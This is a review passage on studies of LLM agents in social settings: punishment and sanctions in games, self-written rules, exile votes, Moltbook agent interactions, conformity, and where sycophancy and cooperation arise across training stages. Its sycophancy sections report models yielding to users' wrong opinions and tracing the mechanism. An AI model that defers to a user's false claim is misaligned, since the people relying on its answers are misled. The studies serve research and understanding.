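Mediation had an advantage because the mediator was free and built into the program, so it could not make mistakes or favor one side. A real market would have to pay for a middleman and find one that everybody trusted. Still, the result agrees with that of Tewolde and colleagues, who compared repeated play, reputation, mediation and contracts in four simpler dilemmas and found mediation and contracts the most effective. Contracts did badly in the market mainly because agreeing on one took so many steps. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 with messages alone.

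Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance. Their later attempts to sabotage the mediated market give a rough idea of how much results can vary. The most effective saboteur instructions lowered honest agents' benefit by 13 percent, while the first and crudest raised it by 14 percent. The gap of about 7 percent between the contracts and messages-only conditions may therefore mean very little, but the 43 percent shortfall under costly sanctions is about three times as large as either of those changes.

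## Whether agents punish when no one has offered them the option

In the games described so far, the researchers supplied the punishment, and the agent only decided whether to use it. A stronger claim is that an agent will devise or volunteer a penalty by itself and accept a loss to impose it. Researchers have looked for this in games with open discussion, in groups of agents that write their own rules, and on a social network for AI agents. Agents readily propose penalties for somebody else to carry out, and they sometimes criticise each other in public. But none of these studies clearly shows an agent devising a penalty and taking a loss to impose it.

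### Punishing the punishers

The earliest of these experiments used GPT-4, a model that is now very old. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapted a game that the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in 1986. In Axelrod's norms game, players can cheat for a gain, and others can give up points to punish them. Each player has a level of boldness (willingness to cheat) and of vengefulness (willingness to punish), and successful players leave more copies of themselves. Vengefulness tends to die out because punishers lose points, and cheating then returns.

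Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, under which players also punish anyone who fails to punish a cheat. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* points out that this works because Axelrod used a single level of vengefulness for both kinds of punishment. If the two kinds can evolve separately, the willingness to punish non-punishers dies out as well.

In the language-model version, seven agents sit a test:

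1. Each agent either takes the test honestly, for about 50 points, or cheats, for about 30 more.
2. The program announces the scores and reveals who cheated.
3. The agents speak in turn. Each speaker either names the next one or uses a "punish" command, which costs it 20 points and takes 90 from its target.

Cheating pays only if a cheat expects less than a third of a punishment per test (30 ÷ 90).

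Horiguchi and colleagues gave their agents the option to punish. The prompt also told each agent how vengeful and how bold to be, with a score out of 7 for each trait and a description of both. They ran groups with high and low scores ten times each, and agents punished often only in groups with high scores on both traits. One would expect this, since the prompts supplied both vengeful agents and cheats for them to punish.

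The prompts left open whom to punish. In two of the ten runs with bold and vengeful agents, nobody punished anyone. In two others, an honest agent punished a cheat, and another cheat retaliated. In runs 1 and 2, where almost everyone cheated, agents punished those who had punished cheating, because they judged that the punishers were disrupting order.

Horiguchi and colleagues call this a type of metanorm, but Axelrod's metanorm penalises players who fail to punish cheats, while these agents penalised players who did punish them. The agents' behaviour is closer to antisocial punishment, and it fits Boyd and Richerson's prediction that punishment can protect a harmful custom. However, two runs with agents told to be bold and vengeful are very weak evidence for that prediction.

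A later version relied less on instructions. The model wrote the agents' personalities, in about ten words each, and over 40 generations high scorers passed theirs on. Cheaters soon disappeared in two of five trials but stayed common in another. Agents generally punished more where there was more cheating, but they still had the punish command.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) concludes that experiments like this one show that language models can sustain norms, but do not reveal which stakes the models bring with them. A stake here is roughly something an agent acts as if it cares about. Horiguchi and colleagues supplied the stakes by setting the traits and the points.

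### Penalties for somebody else to impose

Letting agents write their own rules is a better test of what they would come up with. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan did this in *Internal vs. External* (May 2026) with groups of six agents, all running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The groups gathered resources on a grid, played a public goods game or traded goods, with ten runs of each. They started without rules, but every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments, which were adopted by majority vote. An overseer also eliminated the worst-performing agent every ten turns.

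The researchers compared these groups with an evolutionary search. In the search, a model repeatedly rewrites a set of rules, the program scores each version by simulating a game, and the best versions survive. For the public goods game, the winning set had three rules:

- Contribute all 10 tokens every round.
- Spend one token to punish a player who contributed less than 10 in the previous round.
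- Announce that you will contribute 10.

None of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules adopted anything like peer punishment, in which a member pays to punish another member. But 29 adopted what Niranjani and colleagues call administrative penalties, which the system imposes without any member paying for them. (The paper's text gives the number as "roughly half", but its table lists 29.) One group, for example, required every player to contribute at least 1 percent of its wealth and ordered an automatic deduction for any shortfall. The program had no mechanism for making such deductions, so the penalty was never applied.

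By Niranjani and colleagues' own count, nearly every group voted for sanctions, but the groups left out any sanction that a member would have to pay to impose. This supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, which is that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. The omission may be sensible, because each member would rather let others do the punishing, and an automatic penalty avoids that problem if something enforces it. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, since it asked agents to amend a "constitution", and most constitutions and regulations in human text have an authority impose penalties.

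The result of zero in 30 is also weaker than it sounds. Only the public goods game had a punish action, so 20 of the runs offered no direct way to carry out such a rule (agents on the grid could attack and steal, which is not quite the same). Zero in the remaining ten is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a true rate as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26 percent

In those ten runs, agents could already punish without passing a rule about it. The table also counts only rules in the final constitutions, so it would omit any proposal that lost the vote. The evolutionary search started with a description of the punish action and a score to maximise, so punishment was already an option there too.

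It is unclear whether the agents ever used the punish action. According to the paper's appendix, the "conflict" score in this game is the share of tokens spent on punishment, and it was zero in every run. If the appendix is right, agents without any rules could punish but never did. The evolved rule also never took effect, so any benefit came from the threat of punishment or simply from the instruction to contribute. But the main text contradicts the appendix by defining the same score as free-riding within teams.

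The evolved rules also did harm when the game changed. Niranjani and colleagues lowered the pool's multiplier from 1.5 to 0.75, so every contributed token destroyed value. The rules still required agents to contribute everything and punish anyone who didn't. Groups that followed them scored 0.477 on the paper's measure of stability, below groups with no rules (0.513) and groups that wrote their own (0.536).

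### A vote on exile

Agents may be more willing to vote for penalties when those penalties won't be enforced. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026) introduced GovSim-SelfGovern, a game in which the program carries out whatever the agents enact. Five copies of a model share a fishery for up to 12 rounds and write their laws as short Python programs. The program tests each proposal on a copy of the game and shows voters the immediate effects. Laws that win a majority then run every round.

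Rehm tested eight models from four developers. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round, and the lake can sustainably supply half its capacity. At a capacity of 100, the supply is 50 units, more than enough for everyone. In the harshest setting, capacity falls to 56, so the supply is 28 units, enough for four agents but not five.

The agents made 2,171 valid proposals across the three settings. The table shows the main types.

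| Type of law | Share of proposals | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Exile, with the victim named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Exile, with nobody named in the preview | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Catch limits come with an administrative penalty. If an agent exceeds its limit, the program takes back the excess (all of it, unless a law changes the rate), and no other agent pays anything. Agents passed catch limits much more often than laws that exiled a member, so their preference for administrative penalties seems to hold even when the penalties are real.

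Members seldom agreed to exile someone when a preview showed them who would go. To test whether the preview was responsible, Rehm asked the models to vote on edited versions of a law from one of the games and collected 2,382 usable ballots. Voters approved the removal 8.3 percent of the time when it was immediate and the preview named the victim, and 54.7 percent of the time when it would happen in a later round and the preview named nobody. Two-thirds of the voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most of them apparently understood the law.

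However, agents in this game exile others mainly in response to scarcity, not defection. In another test, the models voted on a law that removed one agent that had broken no rule. Adding a note that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning lowered support for removing a peer by 28 percentage points, while a note that the removed agent would not survive long lowered it by only 10. The models evidently respond to whether a removal follows the rules, but the test had no version in which the target had overfished, so it can't show whether they would exile a defector more readily.

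The agents also did not have to think of exile themselves, because the instructions for writing laws list a field that removes an agent from the game, next to the fields for catch limits and penalties. Agents give up nothing by voting for exile, and in a shortage it leaves more fish for those who stay. GovSim-SelfGovern therefore gives good evidence about which sanctions agents will vote for, but it does not test costly punishment.

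### Complaints on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, comes closer to a setting where agents must volunteer their disapproval. Like Reddit, it has topic-based communities in which members post, comment and vote. People set up the agents, but only agents are supposed to post. The site has no punish command, but an agent can object to a post by voting it down or replying. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, by contrast, agents read in their prompt that reporting violations was every agent's responsibility and that a report could get its target banned. Unprompted criticism would be notable because honest agents in the cheating experiments hardly ever warned their teammates unless a researcher arranged it.

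Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for such criticism in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from a dataset covering 14,490 agents. They counted a post as "action-inducing" if it contained any word from a list that included "use", "run", "should" and "how to", which 18.4 percent of posts did. They counted a reply as enforcing a norm if it contained words or phrases such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". By this measure, replies to action-inducing posts enforced norms more often than replies to other posts.

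The finding is plausible but hard to assess. Manik and Wang call the difference significant but give no rates or statistical test in their results. "Use" and "should" appear in many harmless posts, and a reply that calls an idea "not risky" still contains "risky". Longer posts are more likely to include a listed word and may attract different replies for other reasons. Manik and Wang acknowledge that keywords can miss sarcasm and context, and that they do not know whether any agent acted on the instructions.

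*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger dataset from the site's first month, with 148,335 agents, about 1.04 million posts and 3.16 million comments. It first examined whether communities had settled on shared ways of posting. For each of the 189 communities with at least 100 posts, a program grouped posts with similar meanings, and a language model judged whether the ten most typical posts in each group showed a clear norm. The model found a norm in 406 of the 861 groups, and 130 communities had at least one such group.

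Feng and colleagues compare the similarity among posts with human conformity, but their method can't show that any agent conformed. The program grouped similar posts and the judge saw the ten nearest the centre of each group, so some resemblance was guaranteed. The analysis also doesn't check whether agents changed their style after joining. A single owner running many agents with the same instructions would produce the same pattern. Automated messages for creating a digital token called "mbc-20" made up 57.2 percent of all posts, and 96 percent on one day in February.

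Feng and colleagues also used these messages to test for enforcement. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, they found 886 posts discussing the token messages. A language model classified 305 of them as complaints, such as one that began "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 communities that had received token messages and discussed them, and in 30 of the 60 that discussed the messages without having received any.

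The second group resembles third-party punishment, since those communities had not suffered the spam themselves. But complaints made up fewer than one in 1,000 of the posts that weren't token messages, and most were general remarks about the site that imposed no penalty on the spammers. They show that some agents express disapproval without a prompt from the researchers, but not that agents enforce a norm.

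### Criticism that its target never reads

Criticism can enforce a norm only if it affects someone. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, studied what happened after one agent challenged another. They matched five Moltbook communities with similar ones on Reddit, pairing the philosophy forums on each site, for example. They used Reddit comments from 2018 to 2021 to avoid text written by language models. A program searched replies for phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong", then checked whether the challenged author returned to the thread.

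| Measure | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that reply to another comment | 6.4% | 66.3% |
| Challenges that received any reply | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Challenges after which the author returned | 1.2% | 40.9% |

The keyword search worked much worse on Moltbook. A check by a language model found that only 22 percent of the challenges it flagged there were real, compared with 66 percent on Reddit. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided each reply rate by the search's precision:

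- Moltbook: 1.8 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 8 percent
- Reddit: 58.8 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 89 percent

This assumes that only real challenges received replies, which is probably not exactly true. Even so, the ratio between the sites falls only from about 33 to about 11, which is still a very large gap. The contrast was similar when two language models judged whether the exchange actually resolved the challenge. The resolution rate was 2.4 percent on Moltbook and 47.4 percent on Reddit according to GPT-5.4, and 1.5 and 22.2 percent according to Claude Sonnet 4.6. A human annotator found a rate of 7.3 percent in a sample of 55 Moltbook cases.

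The site's design seems to explain much of this. In a separate experiment with 48,000 generated replies, Zhang and colleagues varied whether an agent could see the challenge, whether it received a notification, and whether it had more than one turn. When GPT-5.4 could see the challenge, 40.9 percent of its replies contained a phrase suggesting a correction or clarification, such as "you're right" or "to clarify". The figure was 7.8 percent when it saw no text and 7.3 percent when it saw a non-challenging comment of the same length on a related topic. Agents can evidently respond to criticism, but on Moltbook they rarely return to read it.

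Other evidence also suggests that agents on the site have little effect on each other. *Agents in the Wild*, which covers 27,269 agents over nine days, reports that 88.8 percent of comments were shallow and only 4.1 percent of interactions were reciprocal, although it also reports that the agents developed forms of governance within three to five days.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested influence more directly. They took an agent's posts in batches, for example of ten, picked out the most and least popular 30 percent by votes, and checked which of the two the next batch resembled more:

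net progress = change in distance from the unpopular posts − change in distance from the popular posts

Distance is the difference in meaning measured by a language tool. The result is positive if an agent moves toward what earned it votes. The average was about zero, and the spread looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Agents also didn't write more like a post after commenting on it.

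This is fairly strong evidence against conformity in what agents write about. It is weaker evidence about rule-following, because an agent could stop posting spam or unsafe advice without changing its usual subjects. Feng and colleagues report that agents responded to votes, posting more after their most popular post and drifting further from their stated personas. But an agent whose most popular post came early will always have more posts after it than before, and the agents were drifting from their personas anyway.

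### Whose disapproval it is

Even a clear rebuke on Moltbook may come from the agent's owner. According to Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed, and a security flaw let people post as any agent. Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents ran on their own. The software behind most activity wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. The measure is

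coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent that posts every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores well above 1, even though the average gap is the same. Li's data covered 55,932 agents and 226,938 posts over 14 days, and 9,838 agents had posted often enough to classify. Of these, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 54.8 percent scored above 1, which Li treats as a sign of human influence.

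Irregular timing is imperfect evidence of human involvement, since a technical fault or a quiet day on the site can also make an agent post irregularly. Promotional language and other signs of human involvement in the posts were unrelated to timing. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but Manik and Wang's assumption that autonomous agents wrote every post is clearly unreliable. Counting only the rebukes from agents that post at regular intervals would be a useful check.

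Regular agents also have instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. In interviews reported in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), owners said they chose the material, direction and limits but not the individual posts. One agent likewise said that its strategy was fixed but that it decided how to carry it out.

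Such instructions could either cause enforcement or prevent it. An agent whose owner cares about security may warn others about risky code because its file includes that instruction. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), one agent's rules require it to avoid strong opinions and to disengage if another agent challenges it. An agent with those rules would count as failing to respond to criticism in Zhang and colleagues' study, even though it would be following its owner's instructions.

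An agent that writes a rebuke also gives up no points, faces little risk of retaliation because its target seldom comes back, and may even earn votes. In experiments with humans, participants must pay to punish others, because willingness to pay distinguishes punishment from cheap talk. The target of a rebuke may also lose little. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for governing knowledge bases that agents share, argues that sanctions on agents cannot rely on deterrence alone, because some agents keep no memory between sessions and social disapproval does them very little harm. It recommends technical measures such as limits on how often an agent can post, which are again administrative penalties.

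## Whether the behaviour comes from pretraining

According to the pretraining hypothesis, a model trained to predict human text learns how people behave in groups and reproduces that behaviour when a prompt describes a similar group. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum thread, a model has to estimate what someone will say after six others have agreed, or what happens to someone who takes more than their share. It may use the same estimates when a prompt describes seven participants or a common pot.

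If the behaviour comes from pretraining, released models may still show it to a different degree than their base versions, because post-training can weaken or strengthen it. The main rival explanation is that post-training creates the behaviour, for example by rewarding agreeable answers.

### Stakes that nobody put in the prompt

The most developed version of the hypothesis comes from *In Search of Machine Normativity*, published in November 2026. Anagnou and Salge begin by defining a norm purely by behaviour, since a definition based on human psychology could miss norms that machines sustain in some other way. They propose three tests:

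1. **Regularity.** Does the behaviour become more uniform across the group?
2. **Social maintenance.** Does the regularity disappear when members can no longer affect anything the others care about? (It still counts if the group maintained it earlier.)
3. **Multiple equilibria.** Do groups that start under similar conditions settle on different versions of the behaviour?

Animals that all drink at the only water hole fail the social maintenance test, because the landscape makes them gather there. High-speed trading firms react to their rivals but fail the multiple equilibria test, because every such market moves toward the highest speed that technology allows. The naming game passes all three tests when groups are small. In large groups it fails the multiple equilibria test, because every group that agrees settles on the same word.

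In the text version of Asch's experiment, the other participants are scripted lines of text that can't react, yet models still conform to them. Anagnou and Salge explain this with an "emulated stake". A stake is something an agent acts as if it cares about. Some stakes, such as an instruction to maximise points, exist only while they are in the prompt, but an emulated stake comes from training and so persists from one prompt to the next. A model trained on text by people who learned from experience to fear disapproval may act as if agreement mattered even when nobody is there to disapprove.

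This idea is broader than the pretraining hypothesis, because Anagnou and Salge say that emulated stakes can come from post-training too.

They also argue that most existing studies can't show what tendencies models already have, because the researchers chose the incentives, such as the points for matching in the naming game, and the results follow largely from those incentives. They propose using prompts that leave the model to decide what matters, comparing base and post-trained versions, and studying groups whose members can really affect each other. Bito and colleagues' fruit-voting experiment does the first of these, since it doesn't reward the model for agreeing.

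One of Anagnou and Salge's examples shows how hard it is to tell where a stake comes from. In a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues, models chose between human-written and machine-written product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries, and they preferred the machine-written ones more often than human raters did. Anagnou and Salge interpret this as an emulated preference for one's own group. But a model may favour phrasing to which it assigns a high probability, which would produce the same result without any group loyalty.

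### Continuing the scene

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) offer a related account of people as well as machines. Its central idea is predictive pattern completion, which means sampling a likely next state from the sequence of earlier ones, much as a language model samples the next word. They model people as acting this way and argue that this can explain why appropriate behaviour depends on context, is often arbitrary and usually comes automatically.

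If the behaviour comes from pretraining, an agent can agree with a unanimous group without wanting approval, because in most stories about meetings, once six people have agreed, the seventh does too. An agent that fines a free-rider may also be continuing a familiar story. As with a social heuristic, the agent doesn't calculate a payoff, but its behaviour should vary more with the setting. The same model might conform in a story about an office and rebel in one about teenagers, whereas a fixed emulated stake, such as a desire for approval, should produce similar behaviour in both.

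The pretraining hypothesis therefore makes three predictions:

- Base models should already show the behaviour.
- The behaviour should change with the scene and people that the prompt describes.
- Changing the pretraining text should change the behaviour.

Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, provide evidence for the second. They describe a base model as a mixture of voices, because its training text comes from countless speakers, and a tuned model as a single helpful voice. They gave base models either a short list of demographic answers or a long life story, then had them divide money with members of their own or the rival US political party. In one human experiment, Democrats gave members of their own party $0.66 more than they gave Republicans, and Republicans favoured their own party by $0.65. With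 life stories, Qwen 2.5 72B produced gaps of $0.72 for Democrats and $0.73 for Republicans. With the short lists, the gaps were $1.66 and $0.26.

This result is about favouring one's own party rather than conformity or punishment, but it points to a problem for tests of both. If a base model's behaviour depends this much on whom the prompt describes, it has no single conformity rate, and a comparison with a tuned model holds only for the prompt used.

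### Conformity before and after instruction tuning

Zhu and colleagues made the most direct comparison and found that the instruction-tuned version conformed less than the base version in all four of their models. The difference was large in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 but small in Mistral and Qwen2, whose base versions already conformed little.

The Gemma and Llama results are hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training creates conformity. Mistral and Qwen2 are a problem for the simplest pretraining hypothesis, since they were also trained on enormous amounts of human text and should conform too. Differences in the training text might explain why the models behave differently, but the experiment can't test that.

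Two weaknesses make even the Gemma and Llama results less decisive. If a base model is worse at multiple-choice questions, more of its right answers will be lucky guesses, which models give up easily. Base models may also be more prone to repeating text, which would raise their scores even if they were not responding to peers. Zhu and colleagues' control for this, in which the participants gave random wrong answers, covers only the tuned version of Llama 3. Running a version without speakers, like Hu and Qu's, on both base and tuned models would separate repetition from response to peers.

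Studies of sycophancy, or agreement with a user, follow more training stages. They test agreement with one person rather than with a group, so they are only indirect evidence about conformity. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured social sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy) from each training stage.

| Stage | Sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 52.9% |
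| After instruction tuning | 83.9% |
| After training on preferences | 87.9% |
| Final model | 86.8% |

The base model already showed the behaviour at about three-fifths of the final rate, and instruction tuning added nearly all the rest. Preference training, in which a model learns to produce the answers that raters favour, added only 4 points, although many researchers attribute the behaviour to this stage.

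Whether sycophancy comes from pretraining may depend partly on the kind of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared stages in five families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Base models already deferred to a claim in the prompt. When the user challenged an answer without offering another, base models mostly kept theirs, but every post-trained version gave up its answer more often than its base did. Running each model with and without the chat format neither created nor removed the behaviour, so the format doesn't explain it.

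An Asch-style prompt contains a claim, the answer the peers give, so yielding to it resembles the deference that base models already show. This casts doubt on Guo and colleagues' view that models yield through "alignment-induced sycophancy" when they are certain and through uncertainty when they are not. The users in their experiment always proposed a specific wrong answer, and base models can defer to those too. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) likewise suggests that instruction tuning rewards deference to whatever the prompt contains, which then extends to claims attributed to a group. Instruction tuning could plausibly increase deference, but the base-model results make it unlikely to be the origin.

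Deference may also begin very early. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes a study of OLMo 2 in which suggested answers began to influence the model within a few billion tokens of pretraining, a small fraction of the total. This suggests a simple tendency to use whatever the prompt contains more than it suggests detailed knowledge of how people act in groups. Both would come from pretraining, but the hypothesis is only about knowledge of group behaviour.

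### Agreement inside the model

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that carry someone else's opinion. They studied attention heads, small components that move information from one position in the text to another. They ran each question with and without a stated wrong opinion, copied one head's output from the run without the opinion into the other, and measured how far this restored the right answer:

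restoration = (score after copying − score with the opinion) ÷ (score without the opinion − score with the opinion)

The score is the model's preference for the right answer over the suggested one. Restoration is 0 if the head makes no difference and 1 if copying its output undoes the whole effect.

In the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small set of early attention heads carried the user's opinion, even when the user described an answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". None of the ten strongest heads met the researchers' criteria for heads that copy text, so literal copying is unlikely to explain this effect. The effect of a bare "Are you sure?" relied largely on other heads, which fits the distinction between claims and challenges.

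Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads in the base model were also among the ten strongest in the tuned one. Post-training strengthened a mechanism that already existed in the base model. The tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads had an average restoration of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. This probably overstates the change, because choosing the tuned model's strongest heads favours that model. Across all the early heads, a head's effect in the tuned model rose by about 1.33 for each unit of its effect in the base model. The heads that retrieve the answer itself hardly changed.

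Stronger opinion heads do not necessarily contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that tuning made a closely related Llama model conform less, because the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues studied only questions on which the model had already given in, so their figures show how much a head contributes to giving in, not how often the model does so. The opinions also came from a single user in Chen and colleagues' study and from a group of peers in Zhu and colleagues'. Tuning teaches a model to serve the user, which could make the user's opinion count for more and the peers' opinions count for less. This is a guess, because none of these studies compared the influence of a user and a group of peers on the same questions at each stage of training.

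YS attributes the large differences in conformity among eight released models to how developers trained them, because conformity did not follow the models' ability. In education scenarios, it ranged from 49 percent in GPT-4o-mini to 99 percent in Llama 3.3 70B. The lack of a match with ability rules it out as a simple explanation, but released models differ in both their pretraining text and their post-training.

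### The word "cooperate"

Evidence on cooperation bears on punishment because an agent that punishes defectors is usually defending cooperation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, studied the two-player prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other nothing. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, and the model's instructions were to maximise its own total.

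Three tuned models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round when they had to answer without reasoning. The tuned Llama 3 8B almost always defected. To see how a decision forms, the researchers used a logit lens, which turns each layer's activations into word probabilities. They considered only the two actions:

*P*(Cooperate) = *e*^(*c*) ÷ (*e*^(*c*) + *e*^(*d*))

Here *c* and *d* are the scores the model gives the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" at that layer.

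| Model | Highest *P*(Cooperate) in late layers | Final *P*(Cooperate) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | about 0.99 | no late drop |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 0.952 | 0.393 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.970 | 0.821 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, tuned | 0.970 | 0.589 |

The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B favoured defection through most of its layers, swung sharply toward cooperation, and swung back at the end. The base version leaned toward cooperation earlier and never swung back. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have restrained an existing tendency to cooperate. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest, as an interpretation, that the tendency comes from the mostly cooperative tone of human text.

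They also intervened directly on the tuned 8B model by fixing the strength of a single pattern in its activations at one layer. As they raised the strength, the probability of cooperating rose from 0 to 0.925. This shows that the pattern can control the choice, but they did not repeat the test on the base model.

The tendency depends on the words for the two actions. When "Circle" and "Square" replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models went from perfect cooperation to mixed play, and the late swing disappeared in the 8B model. None of the four models cooperated consistently in randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels. Human text usually presents cooperating as good, so this dependence on wording fits the pretraining hypothesis. But it also suggests that the models learned an association with a word rather than a general habit of helping a group.

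The base-model evidence is weaker than the rest because it comes from one small model tested with older, less controlled prompts. The prompts also listed "Cooperate" first, which may have affected the result, since label order affected the readings in the neutral games. The main experiments used histories in which both players had repeatedly defected. If the base model saw similar histories, its near-certain cooperation was not very human, since most people stop cooperating with someone who keeps defecting.

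### The same model at three stages

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, October 2026) made a much broader comparison. It covered seven families of open models and tested three versions of each: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Three or more copies of the same version played one another, with the number depending on the game.

The seven games included a public goods game, a game with a shared resource that players could overuse, and a donation game in which the others gain more than the donor gives up. The prompt told agents that there was a 99 percent chance of another round and that their goal was to earn the most points over the long run. Each agent gave a reason before choosing. Every game lasted 200 rounds, and agents saw either the previous two rounds or the previous 40.

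The table averages the cooperation rates at the four payoff levels that the paper reports for each game, with 40 rounds visible.

| Game | Base | Instruction-tuned | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteering, where one volunteer is enough | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Joint project, which needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

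Base models cooperated most in all five games, which fits the idea that the tendency to cooperate comes from pretraining and that post-training reduces it. Most of the drop in cooperation happened during instruction tuning, before any preference training.

Random choice could explain some of the base models' figures more simply. A model that chose at random between two actions would cooperate 50 percent of the time, close to the rates in the public goods and donation games. In the donation game, base models cooperated between 53 and 54 percent of the time whether each point given produced 2.4 points for the others or only 1.1. That looks more like insensitivity to the payoffs than generosity. However, random choice can't explain the other three rates, and base models volunteered less often as the cost of volunteering rose (81 percent at the lowest cost and 70 percent at the highest).

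Liu, Du and colleagues were most interested in the effect of a longer history:

history effect = cooperation with 40 rounds visible − cooperation with two rounds visible

The average over six games was −1.2 points for base models, −8.1 after instruction tuning and −10.9 for the later versions. In five of the seven families, the base model cooperated slightly more with the longer history.

This result fits poorly with the pretraining hypothesis. People base their contributions on what others have given, so a model that had learned human group behaviour in pretraining should respond to a record of past contributions. The tuned models respond to that record more than the base models do. Base models may have learned the human pattern but be unable to apply it to a long list of numbered rounds, or post-training may teach the response. We can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right,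 because each version played against copies of itself, so the histories differed as well as the models.

Post-training does not always change cooperation in the same direction. The researchers followed one model, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages, and a late round of reinforcement learning on following instructions raised cooperation again.

### Which version predicts people better

If post-training overwrites human habits, base models should also be better at predicting what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested this on transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each model read a transcript and assigned a probability to what the participant did next. The measure is

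prediction error = −average of ln *p*(the participant's actual response)

Lower scores are better. The best model, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of *e*^(−1.557), or about 21 percent.

Base models outperformed their post-trained versions in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The gap averaged only 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Post-trained models also give less varied answers, but this alone did not explain the gap.

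This is the best evidence that models learn human behaviour in general during pretraining and that post-training removes some of it. It is weaker evidence about conformity or punishment, which are at most a small part of the data. Predicting what a participant did is also a different task from acting as one, so a model could correctly predict that most people punish free-riders without ever punishing them itself.

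Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model further trained on human choices. Its predictions improved by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments it had not trained on. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing the prediction about training text. It shows that more text about human choices can make a model's predictions more human, although this text came after pretraining.

### Differences between developers

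Released models differ widely in how much they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time on average in one-shot experiments. The models were much more alike in games of coordination and strategic reasoning.

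A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Anthropic's four larger models all had cooperation rates between 69.0 and 71.5 percent. At OpenAI and Google, cooperation changed in opposite directions between generations.

| Product line | Oldest version | Middle version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | 50.3% (GPT-4o) | 38.5% (GPT-4.1) | 6.3% (GPT-5) |
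| Google's Flash models | 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) | 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) | 56.8% (Gemini 3) |

Affonso reports a 33-fold fall in cooperation across OpenAI's models, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Within the Mini line, the fall is eightfold, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time.

Models with similar overall cooperation rates could also behave very differently at the end of a game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth of ten rounds, but never in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in the last round. People usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in that round, so neither model reproduces the human pattern.

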